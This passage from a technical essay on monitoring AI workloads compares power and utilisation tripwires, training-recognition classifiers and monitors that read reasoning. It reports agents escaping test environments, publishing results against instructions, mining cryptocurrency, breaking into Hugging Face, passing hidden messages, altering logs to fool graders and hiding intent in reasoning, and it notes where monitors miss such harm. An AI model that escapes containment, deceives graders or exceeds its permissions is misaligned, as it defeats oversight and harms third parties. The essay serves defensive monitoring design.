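AWS attributes alert fatigue partly to treating every anomaly as equally urgent. For agents, it recommends automated investigation of performance problems, human review of unusual behaviour and immediate escalation of security problems. This works only if the monitor can distinguish the three, and a reading of 5,400 watts could indicate any of them.

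Another approach is to set the number of alarms according to what staff can handle. Bidollahkhani and colleagues compared detectors under a fixed alert budget, such as 1% of readings. But if harmful events are rare enough, nearly all the alarms will still be false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* suggests "waiting-time policies", under which the operator may wait before responding to a signal. This is a middle course between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. Waiting is suitable when an intruder does damage slowly, but it defeats the purpose of a tripwire when the harm takes only minutes.

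### Whether a catastrophe would justify frequent false alarms

The argument for putting up with false alarms rests on the size of the harm. Let H be the loss that a correct stop prevents, C the cost of a false stop and p the share of alarms that are real. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

With p at 3.1%, H must be at least 31 times C for the rule to pay for itself. If a false stop costs $6,000, a correct stop must prevent a loss of more than about $190,000. A runaway agent's bill may well be smaller than that. But if a correct stop would prevent a $10 billion catastrophe, the rule would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 1.6 million were real.

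This argument proves too much, because a large enough H would justify stopping every workload on the slightest suspicion. It also assumes the rule will still be running when the catastrophe approaches. Suppose a strict rule detects 99% of harmful workloads, but operators are so tired of false trips that they keep it off half the time. It then catches only about half of them. A looser rule that detects 80% and always stays on would catch more.

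Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider would, since the provider does not want to flag legitimate customers. The provider, not the regulator, also bears the loss when a false alarm stops work, and it may be able to switch the rule off. A strict threshold is therefore more likely to last if the provider cannot change it alone, or if someone compensates the provider for false alarms.

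Making each stop less disruptive would also help. Wan and colleagues deliberately remove healthy machines along with faulty ones, because finding the exact fault would leave thousands of GPUs idle. In one case, their system replaced six machines with spares, and several days of testing later showed that only two were defective. The four unnecessary removals caused little disruption because training continued on the spares. A tripwire cannot limit the disruption from false alarms this way, because moving a suspicious workload to a spare machine would keep it running.

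## How well metrics tell one workload from another

A tripwire raises many false alarms partly because it detects that a workload has changed without identifying the new workload. Whether metrics can also identify the kind of work is a separate question with its own evidence.

Departure detection compares a workload with its own baseline and flags anything unusual. Recognition compares it with examples of a particular kind of work, such as recordings of training runs, and flags work that resembles them. A five per cent rule only detects departures. Suppose the example server may be used to answer requests but not to train models. If users start sending longer documents and power rises from 5,000 to 5,400 watts, the rule stops permitted work. It also misses a training run that replaces the requests and averages the same 5,000 watts. A system that recognised training well would get both cases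 right, but it would let a cryptocurrency miner run, because mining isn't training. Most of the best published results come from recognition, so they are not evidence that a five per cent rule works.

### A five per cent rule on each metric

*Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* gives average readings for an L40S GPU in six states. These averages are enough to work out what simple rules for flagging departures from a baseline would have detected. The researchers took ten samples a second, typically for five minutes per state. The memory attack, RowHammer, reads the same rows of memory so often that data in neighbouring rows can change.

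| State | Power | Change from idle | Utilisation | Outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 W | – | 0% | – |
| Inference | under 90 W | – | 0% | 627 KB/s |
| Training | 348.9 W | +682% | 99.7% | – |
| Stand-in for a miner | 87.2 W | +96% | 0% | 41 KB/s |
| Simulated data theft | 33.6 W | −25% | 0% | 603 KB/s |
| Memory attack | 237 W | +431% | 100% | 752 KB/s |

If idle power is the baseline, a band of five per cent either side runs from 42.4 to 46.8 watts. The miner, the memory attack, the training and the theft all lie outside this band, but the theft lies below it, so a rule that checks only for rises in power would miss it. The rule can't tell the four workloads apart, and the legitimate training departs furthest from the baseline.

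A rule on utilisation does much worse. If the baseline is 0%, a 5% band around it has no width, so any reading above 0% would trip the rule, but the miner and the theft both read 0% and would go undetected. If the baseline is training, at 99.7%, the memory attack's 100% falls within the band. The attack draws 32% less power than training, so a power rule would catch it.

Inference is the natural baseline for outgoing traffic, and it gives a band from 596 to 658 kilobytes per second. Traffic during the theft was 603 kilobytes per second, within that band, so a traffic rule meant to catch stolen data would have missed it, though it would have flagged the miner.

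Whether a temperature change triggers the rule depends on the unit. The GPU was at 29.8°C when idle and 35.2°C under the miner, a rise of 18%. In kelvins, the same rise is only 1.8%, which doesn't trigger the rule. A temperature threshold should therefore be set in degrees rather than as a percentage.

Two of the readings are hard to explain. The first is the miner's 0% utilisation. The miner ran the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, and by NVIDIA's definition a kernel that runs continuously gives 100%. The paper treats the 0% as characteristic of mining, but utilisation was also 0% during legitimate inference, and the simulated miner may have done very little computing. The second is the theft program's transfer rate of 603 kilobytes per second. The program repeatedly copied one gigabyte off the GPU, but at that rate it would have moved about 180 megabytes in five minutes,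 less than a fifth of one copy.

The paper concludes that a combination of metrics separates all six states. The evidence is weak because there was only one run per state. Six sets of averages will nearly always differ somewhere, and nobody knows how much a second run would have differed from the first. The programs were also simple imitations; "inference", for example, was a two-layer network with regular pauses. Each program had the GPU to itself, because in earlier runs on shared GPUs other users' jobs had pushed utilisation to 99% in what was supposed to be the idle state. A live service on shared hardware would have that problem all the time.

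### Recognising training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested recognition on a much larger scale. They recorded 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, rendering, mining and idling. Once a second, they took the nine readings listed earlier, including power, utilisation, memory use and temperature.

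They divided the recordings into short windows and described each window with 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each reading. Others measure how closely a reading resembles itself a few seconds earlier, which reveals a repeating cycle. A random forest, here a set of 400 decision trees, then classified each window. Each tree used labelled examples to learn a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The trees then voted on whether the window contained training.

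| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training that the classifier recognised | 98.9% |
| Precision | Share of "training" verdicts that were right | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other work that it called training | 3.1% |

These results are for 30-second windows from runs not used to train the classifier. With five-second windows, accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%.

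Judging from the figures, training made up a little over half of the test, which partly explains the high precision. Precision would fall sharply if training were rare. A live server that only answered requests would produce about 176 false positives a day if the monitor scored a window every 15 seconds, as in the experiment, and the same false-positive rate applied to every window.

The classifier transferred well to new hardware when it had learned from a variety of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each of the nine. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in its text and 99.8% in its table. Training on only one model was less reliable. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre GPU and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained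 on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre GPU.

Many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so these tests are better evidence about new hardware than about new kinds of work. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one ordinary workload at a time instead, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Accuracy averaged 92.2% on workloads deliberately disguised in ways the classifier had not seen, with a low of 42.6% for the hardest type of disguise.

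All these results depend on the readings being genuine, as the paper states. Without safeguards, someone who controls the server's software could return false ones. Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, signed data, and protection for the monitoring software. They assumed these safeguards in their experiment but did not build them.

The experiment is good evidence that undisguised training on a single server is recognisable. It is weaker evidence about live AI services, because the tests used at most eight GPUs and did not include inference for many users at once, which is most of what such a service does.

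### Why the pattern matters more than the level

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same number of tokens, because it also requires computing how to adjust the model's weights. Training doesn't necessarily draw three times the power, though, because a busy GPU may run close to its limit in both cases and process fewer tokens per second when training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a fixed range of a single metric, arithmetic intensity, could identify training. Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an H100, 101 (35%) had values within the range for training. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy, making more than five times as many errors as the random forest.

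The version of the classifier proposed for practical use first decides whether the work is AI, using every feature, including average power and memory use. It then discards those averages and uses rhythm and variation to separate training from inference, partly so that nobody can cause a misclassification by matching a particular level. A five per cent rule relies entirely on the level that this second step discards.

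Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, got a similar result without using the GPU's own sensors. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic speed does, so it appears as a brief, quieter phase.

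An outside probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but this one could not enforce a five per cent rule because it responds only to changes in current. A steady current produces no signal, whatever its size. An operator would need a second instrument to monitor the level of the current as well as its pattern. The experiment also provides little evidence about mixed traffic, because each recording held one workload running in a loop. The evidence for whole sites is even more indirect, because Kimpson and colleagues generated their traces with a mathematical model developed to study the stability of power grids.

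### Departure from a recorded pattern

A detector that flags departures from a baseline can also use patterns, and with the right features it can be as sensitive as one trained to recognise a particular workload. The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* learns only from recordings of permitted work, and none of its 25 features depends on the size of the current. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, but only 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The monitor caught all 188 test episodes, as did a classifier that had learned from labelled examples of training.

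The monitor still can't identify what it has found. When the recordings left out prefill, an ordinary part of answering a request, the monitor flagged every window of it. The paper also describes a positive control, in which the verifier, the outsider checking the operator, gives the monitor known training to see whether it flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of the training, whereas one with a badly chosen set of recordings flagged 0.17%. The owner of the example server could test the five per cent rule in the same way, by running a harmless program that adds 300 watts.

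These results come from one GPU running a small model with 168 million parameters. They don't show how long a recorded pattern would stay valid on a service whose software and users keep changing.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares each new run of a program with a recording from trusted runs. The recording contains counters such as the number of instructions executed and the amount of memory read. Small marker functions before and after each kernel let the software divide the recording into segments. ShadowScope then calculates the correlation between each new segment and its reference. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and a value above 0.8 counts as a match. After four mismatches in a row, ShadowScope marks the kernel as compromised.

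The same method, applied to power, can give different results from a five per cent rule. Suppose the example server's reference readings are 4,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 6,000 watts in four successive seconds. If every reading in the next run is ten per cent higher, the correlation is still 1, but the average rises from 5,000 to 5,500 watts, which triggers the rule. If the next run's readings are instead 4,000, 6,000, 4,000 and 6,000 watts, the correlation is zero, but the average is still 5,000 watts, which does not trigger the rule.

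Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on two GPU models. Average detection rates ranged from 95% to 100%, and average false-positive rates from 2% to 9%. In one attack, an image-recognition network skipped a layer, which left its trace one segment short. A sorting program had the worst result, a false-positive rate of 25%. Some of its kernels finished so quickly that the counters supplied fewer than 20 readings.

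This approach suits a fixed program that does nearly the same thing every time. The markers can report the size of the input so that the software can choose a suitable reference. However, the only AI models in the tests were image classifiers, so the paper did not test language models, whose answers vary in length. Running another program on the same GPU also disturbed the trace. On a separate similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and Almusaddar and colleagues warn that this could cause more false alarms. They assume, as Rahman and Tajdari do, that nobody has tampered with the counters.

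### When the readings disappear

All these methods need readings to compare, and sometimes there are none. Bidollahkhani and colleagues based their finding about vanishing GPU readings on seven incidents at a German computing centre. They had complete records for five, and at least some readings disappeared in all five. In one case, in June 2025, readings disappeared many hours before the centre's routine health check found the fault.

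If one of the eight GPUs' readings is missing, this triggers a five per cent rule based on their total power, but not one based on the average of the remaining readings, because that average stays at 500 watts. The monitor should therefore count the readings it receives and treat a missing one as a separate event.

The evidence for this is partly circular, because Bidollahkhani and colleagues used the drop in the number of readings to set the time of each failure, so the drop was bound to coincide with the failure. The drop is also a sign that a GPU has already failed, so it doesn't give advance warning.

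The study does report earlier warnings, but they predicted unusual drift, mainly in GPU memory temperature, rather than confirmed failures. One detector that used only GPU readings gave an average of 20 minutes' notice. When it also used information about the monitoring system and the rest of the server, the average rose to 70 minutes, although the median was only 15. The data had only one reading every ten minutes, too few for a tripwire that must act in seconds. The study covers hardware faults, not misuse. An intruder who switched off the monitoring could also cause missing readings, so a gap is a reason to investigate but isn't enough to identify the cause.

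### Combining departure and recognition

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to widen the threshold, but this delays detection. Chen and colleagues give the example of Mycroft, a monitoring system that reports a problem only after network bandwidth has dropped by 50%.

Another way is to look for an innocent explanation before raising the alarm. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a system that finds statistical departures, then checks them against the known workload, the behaviour of similar machines and physical consistency. The researchers tested it on 79 days of past records from working computers, with 29 real failures and 140 injected faults. Precision was 91.3% and recall 81.7%. If each event counts once, the system found about 138 of the 169 and raised about 13 false alarms. With only the real failures, the same recall would give about 24 correct alarms alongside those 13, a precision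 of about 65%. The system's performance in live use is still unknown.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a middle category for uncertain cases. Their method compares a job's total arithmetic, its arithmetic per second and the bandwidth between its servers with fixed limits. A job above all three limits counts as "training", and a job below all three counts as "non-training". A job above only one or two counts as "potentially training", and an inspector can then look into it.

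Seferis and Fist offer no measurements, and their limits might not distinguish training from a large inference service. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100, the site with 1,000 example servers could pass that limit in about 35 hours, whatever it was running. Its speed and connections might well exceed the other two limits too.

On the example server, a five per cent departure from baseline could start a recognition check instead of an immediate stop. If the next 30 seconds looked like training, the system would stop the job; otherwise, it would alert a person. This would avoid stopping much harmless work, but it would still miss training that stays within the five per cent band, because the check would never start. An operator worried mainly about unauthorised training should run the recogniser continuously, since reading the nine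 sensors doesn't measurably slow the workload. The operator can then use the deviation rule to look for kinds of change that the recogniser hasn't learned.

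## What compute metrics miss, and what recent incidents show

Rules that detect departures and classifiers that recognise training both depend on harmful work changing the readings. Some harm changes them too little to stand out, and some happens where nothing is measured. Designers need to know where these gaps are, because they could otherwise mistake a tripwire that never fires for evidence that all is well.

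### Harm that needs no extra computation

An agent can do lasting damage with one short action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on a problem unaided for very long periods. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got around the restrictions on its test environment and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it and used the method.

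Publishing a ten-kilobyte file adds less than 0.2 kilobytes per second to a one-minute average of network traffic, and its effect on a server's power draw is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The model had spent an hour looking for a way out, long enough for a tripwire to react, but it was reasoning and running commands much as it did in its permitted work, so there is no reason to expect that its power draw changed.

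On another occasion, when many of the model's commands had got stuck, it issued one that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the episode as low in severity. If the command had worked, power might well have dropped enough to trigger a five per cent rule, but only after the programs had ended. A tripwire can limit harm that builds up over seconds or hours, but for harm that happens all at once, the operator needs controls that act beforehand, such as requiring a person to approve anything the agent publishes or deletes.

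### Small, slow and familiar changes

Averaging reduces false trips but can also hide a real change. Suppose a hidden program adds a steady 200 watts to the example server, whose one-second readings are independent and have a standard deviation of 100 watts. A rule that checks every reading trips within about three seconds, because ordinary variation puts 31% of readings above the 5,250-watt limit. A rule that checks one-minute averages takes about 13 days to trip, because those averages have a standard deviation of only 13 watts and seldom rise from around 5,200 watts to the limit. By then the program has used 62 kilowatt-hours.

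The faster rule also produces more than 1,000 false trips a day. A cumulative sum would detect the 200-watt rise within seconds and with far fewer false trips, but it would still miss a rise that is smaller than its allowance or slow enough for a rolling baseline to follow.

The rule also misses behaviour that was already present in the reference period, whatever the threshold. If a cryptocurrency miner accounted for 300 of the 5,000 watts throughout that period, the rule does not trigger while the miner runs, but it does trigger when someone removes the miner.

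### Readings and machines beyond the operator's control

Anyone who controls a server's software, including an AI agent, may be able to falsify its readings. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives some evidence that models will interfere with records. The models involved sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to deceive the software that graded them. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

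Designers can defend against this by keeping at least one instrument that the workload cannot alter, such as a meter on the supply cable, and comparing its readings with the software's. They can also check that the readings vary as real ones do. If the example server's power normally varies by 100 watts, sixty identical readings in a row are more likely to come from a frozen sensor or a false feed than from steady work, even though each is within the band.

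Even with accurate instruments, an operator cannot record a baseline for a server that is missing from its inventory. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, describes "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that business units set up without any review by the company's technical staff. Mandiant also found that AI projects generally lacked inventories showing which hardware, software and networks a company uses and how they connect.

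A company may also have no AI hardware to monitor. Most of the organisations that Mandiant works with use other companies' models as they are or build them into their own products. When such a company's agent sends a request, electricity use rises in the provider's data centre, so the company can count requests, tokens and spending but has no power reading to compare with them. If its agent does damage on somebody else's computers, any extra processing this requires may appear only on the victim's meters.

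### Dilution

The same extra work looks smaller when the meter covers more machines. The apparent change is

extra power / normal power of everything on the meter.

The site with 1,000 example servers normally draws five megawatts. If ten extra servers start work, they add at most 50 kilowatts, or 1%, which would not trigger a 5% rule on the site's supply. They add the full 50 kilowatts only if they were previously switched off. If they were idling at 1,580 watts each, with 580 watts for the eight GPUs and 1,000 for everything else, site power rises by only 34 kilowatts, or 0.7%, even though each of the ten servers draws more than three times as much power as before.

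Meters at intermediate levels help only if the extra servers are close together. In a hall of 100 servers, ten extra ones raise the normal power draw by 10%, but one raises it by only 1%. The operator can't count on all ten being in the same hall.

A tighter threshold for the whole site may help, depending on how the servers' power varies. If each server's power varies independently, 50 kilowatts is nearly 16 times the site's standard deviation and easy to detect. If all the servers rise and fall together with demand, 50 kilowatts is only half a standard deviation and hard to detect, unless a conditional baseline removes the effect of demand.

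Dilution affects token counts as well as power readings. If a service runs 1,000 similar agents and one of them starts to use ten times its usual number of tokens, the service's total rises by only 0.9%. The operator therefore needs readings for each server or agent, and has to accept more false alarms from running 1,000 rules instead of one. For machines that should be off or idle, the monitor doesn't need a percentage threshold, because it can compare the servers in use with the list of scheduled jobs and report any server that is busy without a scheduled job.

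### The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining

A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found one of its agents mining cryptocurrency. The team was training ROME, a model that writes software and does other tasks with tools. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), mentions the mining in a section on safety data, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it to wider attention in March.

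The warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which controls connections between the network and the outside. Early one morning, it reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started those steps itself, without being asked to in any task.

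*Let It Flow* says that the mining diverted GPU capacity from training and raised costs, but it doesn't say how many GPUs were involved, for how long, or what power they drew, so we can't tell whether a five per cent rule would have fired. On the example server, if mining took over one of the eight GPUs and raised its power from 500 watts to the 700-watt maximum, the total would rise by 200 watts and stay within the band. If mining took over two GPUs, the total would rise by 400 watts and the rule would stop the job.

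Power is a poor metric for detecting this kind of diversion, because mining and training both keep a GPU busy. Completed work is a better metric. If one GPU in eight switches to mining and the others keep training, training should slow by about an eighth while power stays much the same. A rule on training steps per kilowatt-hour could detect that drop. The rule would need a wide tolerance, because an agent's tasks vary in length. The agent's intermittent activity would also have been harder to detect than a steady loss, and earlier runs would have been an unreliable baseline because the agent misbehaved in several of them.

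The firewall's policy rules did not need a baseline, because a single forbidden connection is enough to break a rule about where traffic may go. Besides mining, the agent opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, which would have used almost no computing power. Telemetry became useful after the alarm, when it helped the team find which training episodes had caused the traffic.

This account comes from the team that built the agent, and Axios bases its story on the same paper. The account is good evidence that such behaviour can arise in training without an attacker, but it does not show how often this happens.

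### The runaway accounting agent

Usage metrics would have been far more effective in a case that Mandiant investigated. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, a company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop, without any attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

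Those figures come to 250 calls a minute, or about $830 a minute. Help Net Security doesn't give the agent's normal rate. If it was five calls a minute, the loop multiplied it by 50, and almost any threshold would have caught it. AWS's suggested limit of three times the baseline, checked once a minute, would have stopped the agent after a minute or two, at a cost of roughly $800–1,700. A five per cent threshold would have been no faster, and it would also have stopped the agent whenever it made six calls in a minute instead of five.

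A fixed spending cap could have done as well, since a $1,000 cap takes effect after 72 seconds at that rate. But a fixed cap has to allow for the busiest legitimate day. If closing the accounts at the end of the month legitimately costs $10,000, the cap must be at least that high, and on an ordinary day the loop can run for 12 minutes before reaching it. A deviation rule can use a different baseline for the end of the month.

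A power rule might have missed the loop. In the earlier conditional baseline, each request per second adds 30 watts to the example server. The loop made just over four calls a second, which would add about 125 watts, half the threshold. Expensive calls could well need more power than that, but a large provider would also spread them over many servers. Spending was the better metric here because it measured the harm most directly.

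Mandiant advises companies to watch for sudden changes in token use, such as spikes in the ratio of input to output. It also recommends checking the order in which an agent uses its tools, for instance when it reads a database and immediately calls an outside service. A count would miss this sequence, since two calls may be too few to affect any total. This check requires a record of which tools the agent used and in what order, but not the data that passed through them.

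### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model could attack computer systems. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for solutions to the test's tasks. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before and after the break-in.

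| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | Staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes an internal server unavailable, and monitoring raises an alert | OpenAI takes the server offline and withdraws the agents' credentials |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
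| 19 July | The security tool reports unusual calls concerning accounts and permissions | Staff begin stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

The June alert was correct, and it came two weeks before the break-in. Responders found that the agents were leaving messages for one another on the internal server that supplied software packages. An automatic stop tied to that alert would have ended the run. But the base-rate problem applies to security alerts as much as to power readings. A test of hacking ability will often produce activity that looks like hacking, so the same rule could have stopped many evaluations that were going as planned.

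A resource metric would have had its best chance of giving early warning in early July, when heavy activity on the package server went on for some time before the server failed. A rule on the server's request rate might have fired before the outage, but this is a guess because OpenAI doesn't publish the request counts. The rule would have had to monitor the package server, since a rule on the GPUs that ran the models might not have fired. Agents use GPUs in much the same way whether they are solving a task or looking for a way around it.

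Stopping the activity was not enough. OpenAI replaced the server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. An automatic stop based on processing metrics would have left them with the same problem, because responders cannot tell from a high request rate what the requests are for.

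The alert on 19 July led to the discovery, eight days after the break-in began. It concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems and depended on the kind of call, not the amount of computing. Investigators following it up found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and realised on 20 July that the two companies might be investigating the same event.

The message board also shows how misconduct can enter a baseline. The first message dates from 12 May, and the unauthorised internet access began in late May. A baseline built from June's readings would have included weeks of messages between agents and possibly some of that access, so later activity of the same kind would have looked normal.

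OpenAI did find a connection between misconduct and a processing metric. An agent could become more likely to use the message board or take part in the break-in as its task got harder and as it used more reasoning tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there.

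High token use is better treated as a reason to look at what the agent is doing than as a trigger for stopping it automatically. OpenAI gave the agents large token allowances to measure the most they could do, and an honest attempt at a hard problem also takes many tokens. A token limit low enough to stop most of the misconduct would also have stopped much of the work the test was meant to measure.

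### Reading the model's reasoning and actions

Checking what an agent is doing means reading its text. A monitoring program, often another AI model, can read the commands the agent runs along with its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI reports that the models in the July incident reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the test's grading software. It also claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company reached that conclusion afterwards, knowing what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than a detection in live use.

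The argument for reading whole sessions is that a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The unauthorised GitHub posting is an example, since writing code and uploading a file are both ordinary steps for a programming agent. The posting was wrong because it breached an earlier instruction. A monitor can recognise the breach only if it has access to that instruction, which power readings don't contain.

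After the posting and similar incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a session as it runs and can pause it until the user decides whether to let the work continue. In a test, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The test was imperfect because a model may behave differently each time a case is replayed. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often. Reading content reduces some errors but doesn't eliminate them, as Snowflake's 561 false alarms showed.

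This monitoring also uses much more computing than reading sensors. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The company requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also monitors every use of Astra with tools, because it thought this more recent model might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that classifiers pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can call in staff. OpenAI told a reporter that it would not charge customers for the monitoring, but has not said what share of its total computing it monitors.

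At the earlier price of $3 per GPU-hour, the example server costs $24 an hour to run. Monitoring at 20% would add $4.80 an hour, or about $42,000 a year. If the monitor ran on the same server and its work was equivalent to 20 more requests per second, it would also raise power by 600 watts and trip the five per cent rule. The operator would then have to run the monitor elsewhere or measure a new baseline with it switched on.

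A more basic objection is that the reasoning may mislead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic scientists, which found that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. The Next Web quotes earlier OpenAI research which found that the method doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour "and can cause a model to hide its intent". A monitor should read commands as well as reasoning, because commands have to carry out an action to have any effect and are therefore harder to disguise.

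### What metrics still offer

Metrics avoid several of these difficulties. They cost little to collect, they don't require anyone to read private text, and a model cannot change its electricity use by describing its work differently.

| | Processing metrics | Reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Close to none | About 20% of the inference it monitors, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Private text | Not needed | The monitor has to read it |
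| One harmful command | Usually too small to notice | Visible in a complete log |
| An intruder's program outside the agent | Visible if it uses enough resources | Absent from the agent's text |
| Help for the person who investigates | A time, a machine and an amount | A record of what the agent did and its stated reasons |

The row about an intruder's program shows an important advantage of metrics. If someone steals a password and starts a miner on the example server, no model writes any reasoning about it, so a monitor that reads reasoning has nothing to examine. A power meter might detect the miner.

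Privacy matters most when the operator and the user are different organisations. A hospital might let its cloud provider record power and token counts, but not patients' questions. Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from inference using only a probe around the supply cables, but that reveals much less than the text of a conversation. A monitor that reads content can limit what it keeps. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that examines agents' scripts in memory for malicious code and stores nothing unless it identifies an incident. The user still has to trust Google to discard the text, which isn't necessary with a meter on the cable because it never receives any.

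Compute metrics do not depend on what a model writes, but this is valuable only when the harm uses significant resources. A model that conceals its motives still needs a lot of electricity to train another model, but hardly any to publish a secret. Metrics are therefore a useful check on large computing jobs, even if nobody trusts the model's reasoning, but a very weak check on an agent with access to valuable files.

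### Google's two-stage detector

Google has combined the two approaches in a service, still in a limited trial, for companies that run agents on its cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes fast statistical and machine-learning checks that screen all sessions and select the unusual ones. A language model then assesses whether the agent in each selected session has gone outside its intended role. If a case needs closer study, a further layer examines individual tool calls.

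Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a case in which a user asks an agent for a shop's stock list, 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has copied the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical check selects the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%. It also suggests remedies, such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

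The 95% is the system's own estimate for one case, and neither account gives how often such findings are correct. An invented example shows what the design can gain and lose. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful. The statistical check selects 60% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the sessions it reads, the language model reports 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

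| | Reads every session | Reads selected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions read | 100,000 | 5,055 |
| Harmful sessions found | 90 | 54 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.3% | 35% |

The two-stage design cuts false alarms by 95% but misses 36 harmful sessions that the language model would have detected. The gain may be smaller in practice, because harmless sessions that look odd to a statistical check may also look odd to a language model. If the model wrongly reported 10% of these sessions instead of 2%, there would be about 500 false alarms, and only a tenth of all alarms would be real.

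Reading only the selected 5% of sessions saves a lot of compute, but less than the number of sessions suggests, because unusual sessions tend to be long. If reading a session takes 20% of the compute used to run it, and the selected sessions are of ordinary length, the overhead falls to 1%. If they instead use four times as many tokens as the others, they account for 17% of all tokens, and the overhead is about 3.5%.

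Google's service doesn't stop anything by default. It runs separately from the agent, so it adds no delay, but a harmful action may be complete before the finding appears. A developer can program the agent to check the findings and block further tool calls when the severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This setup can interrupt long sessions like the stock-list one, but it would not have prevented a one-off unauthorised posting.

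The design is also less private than monitoring metrics alone. Google's service works only if customers record what users ask and what the agent answers, even though the language model reads only selected sessions.

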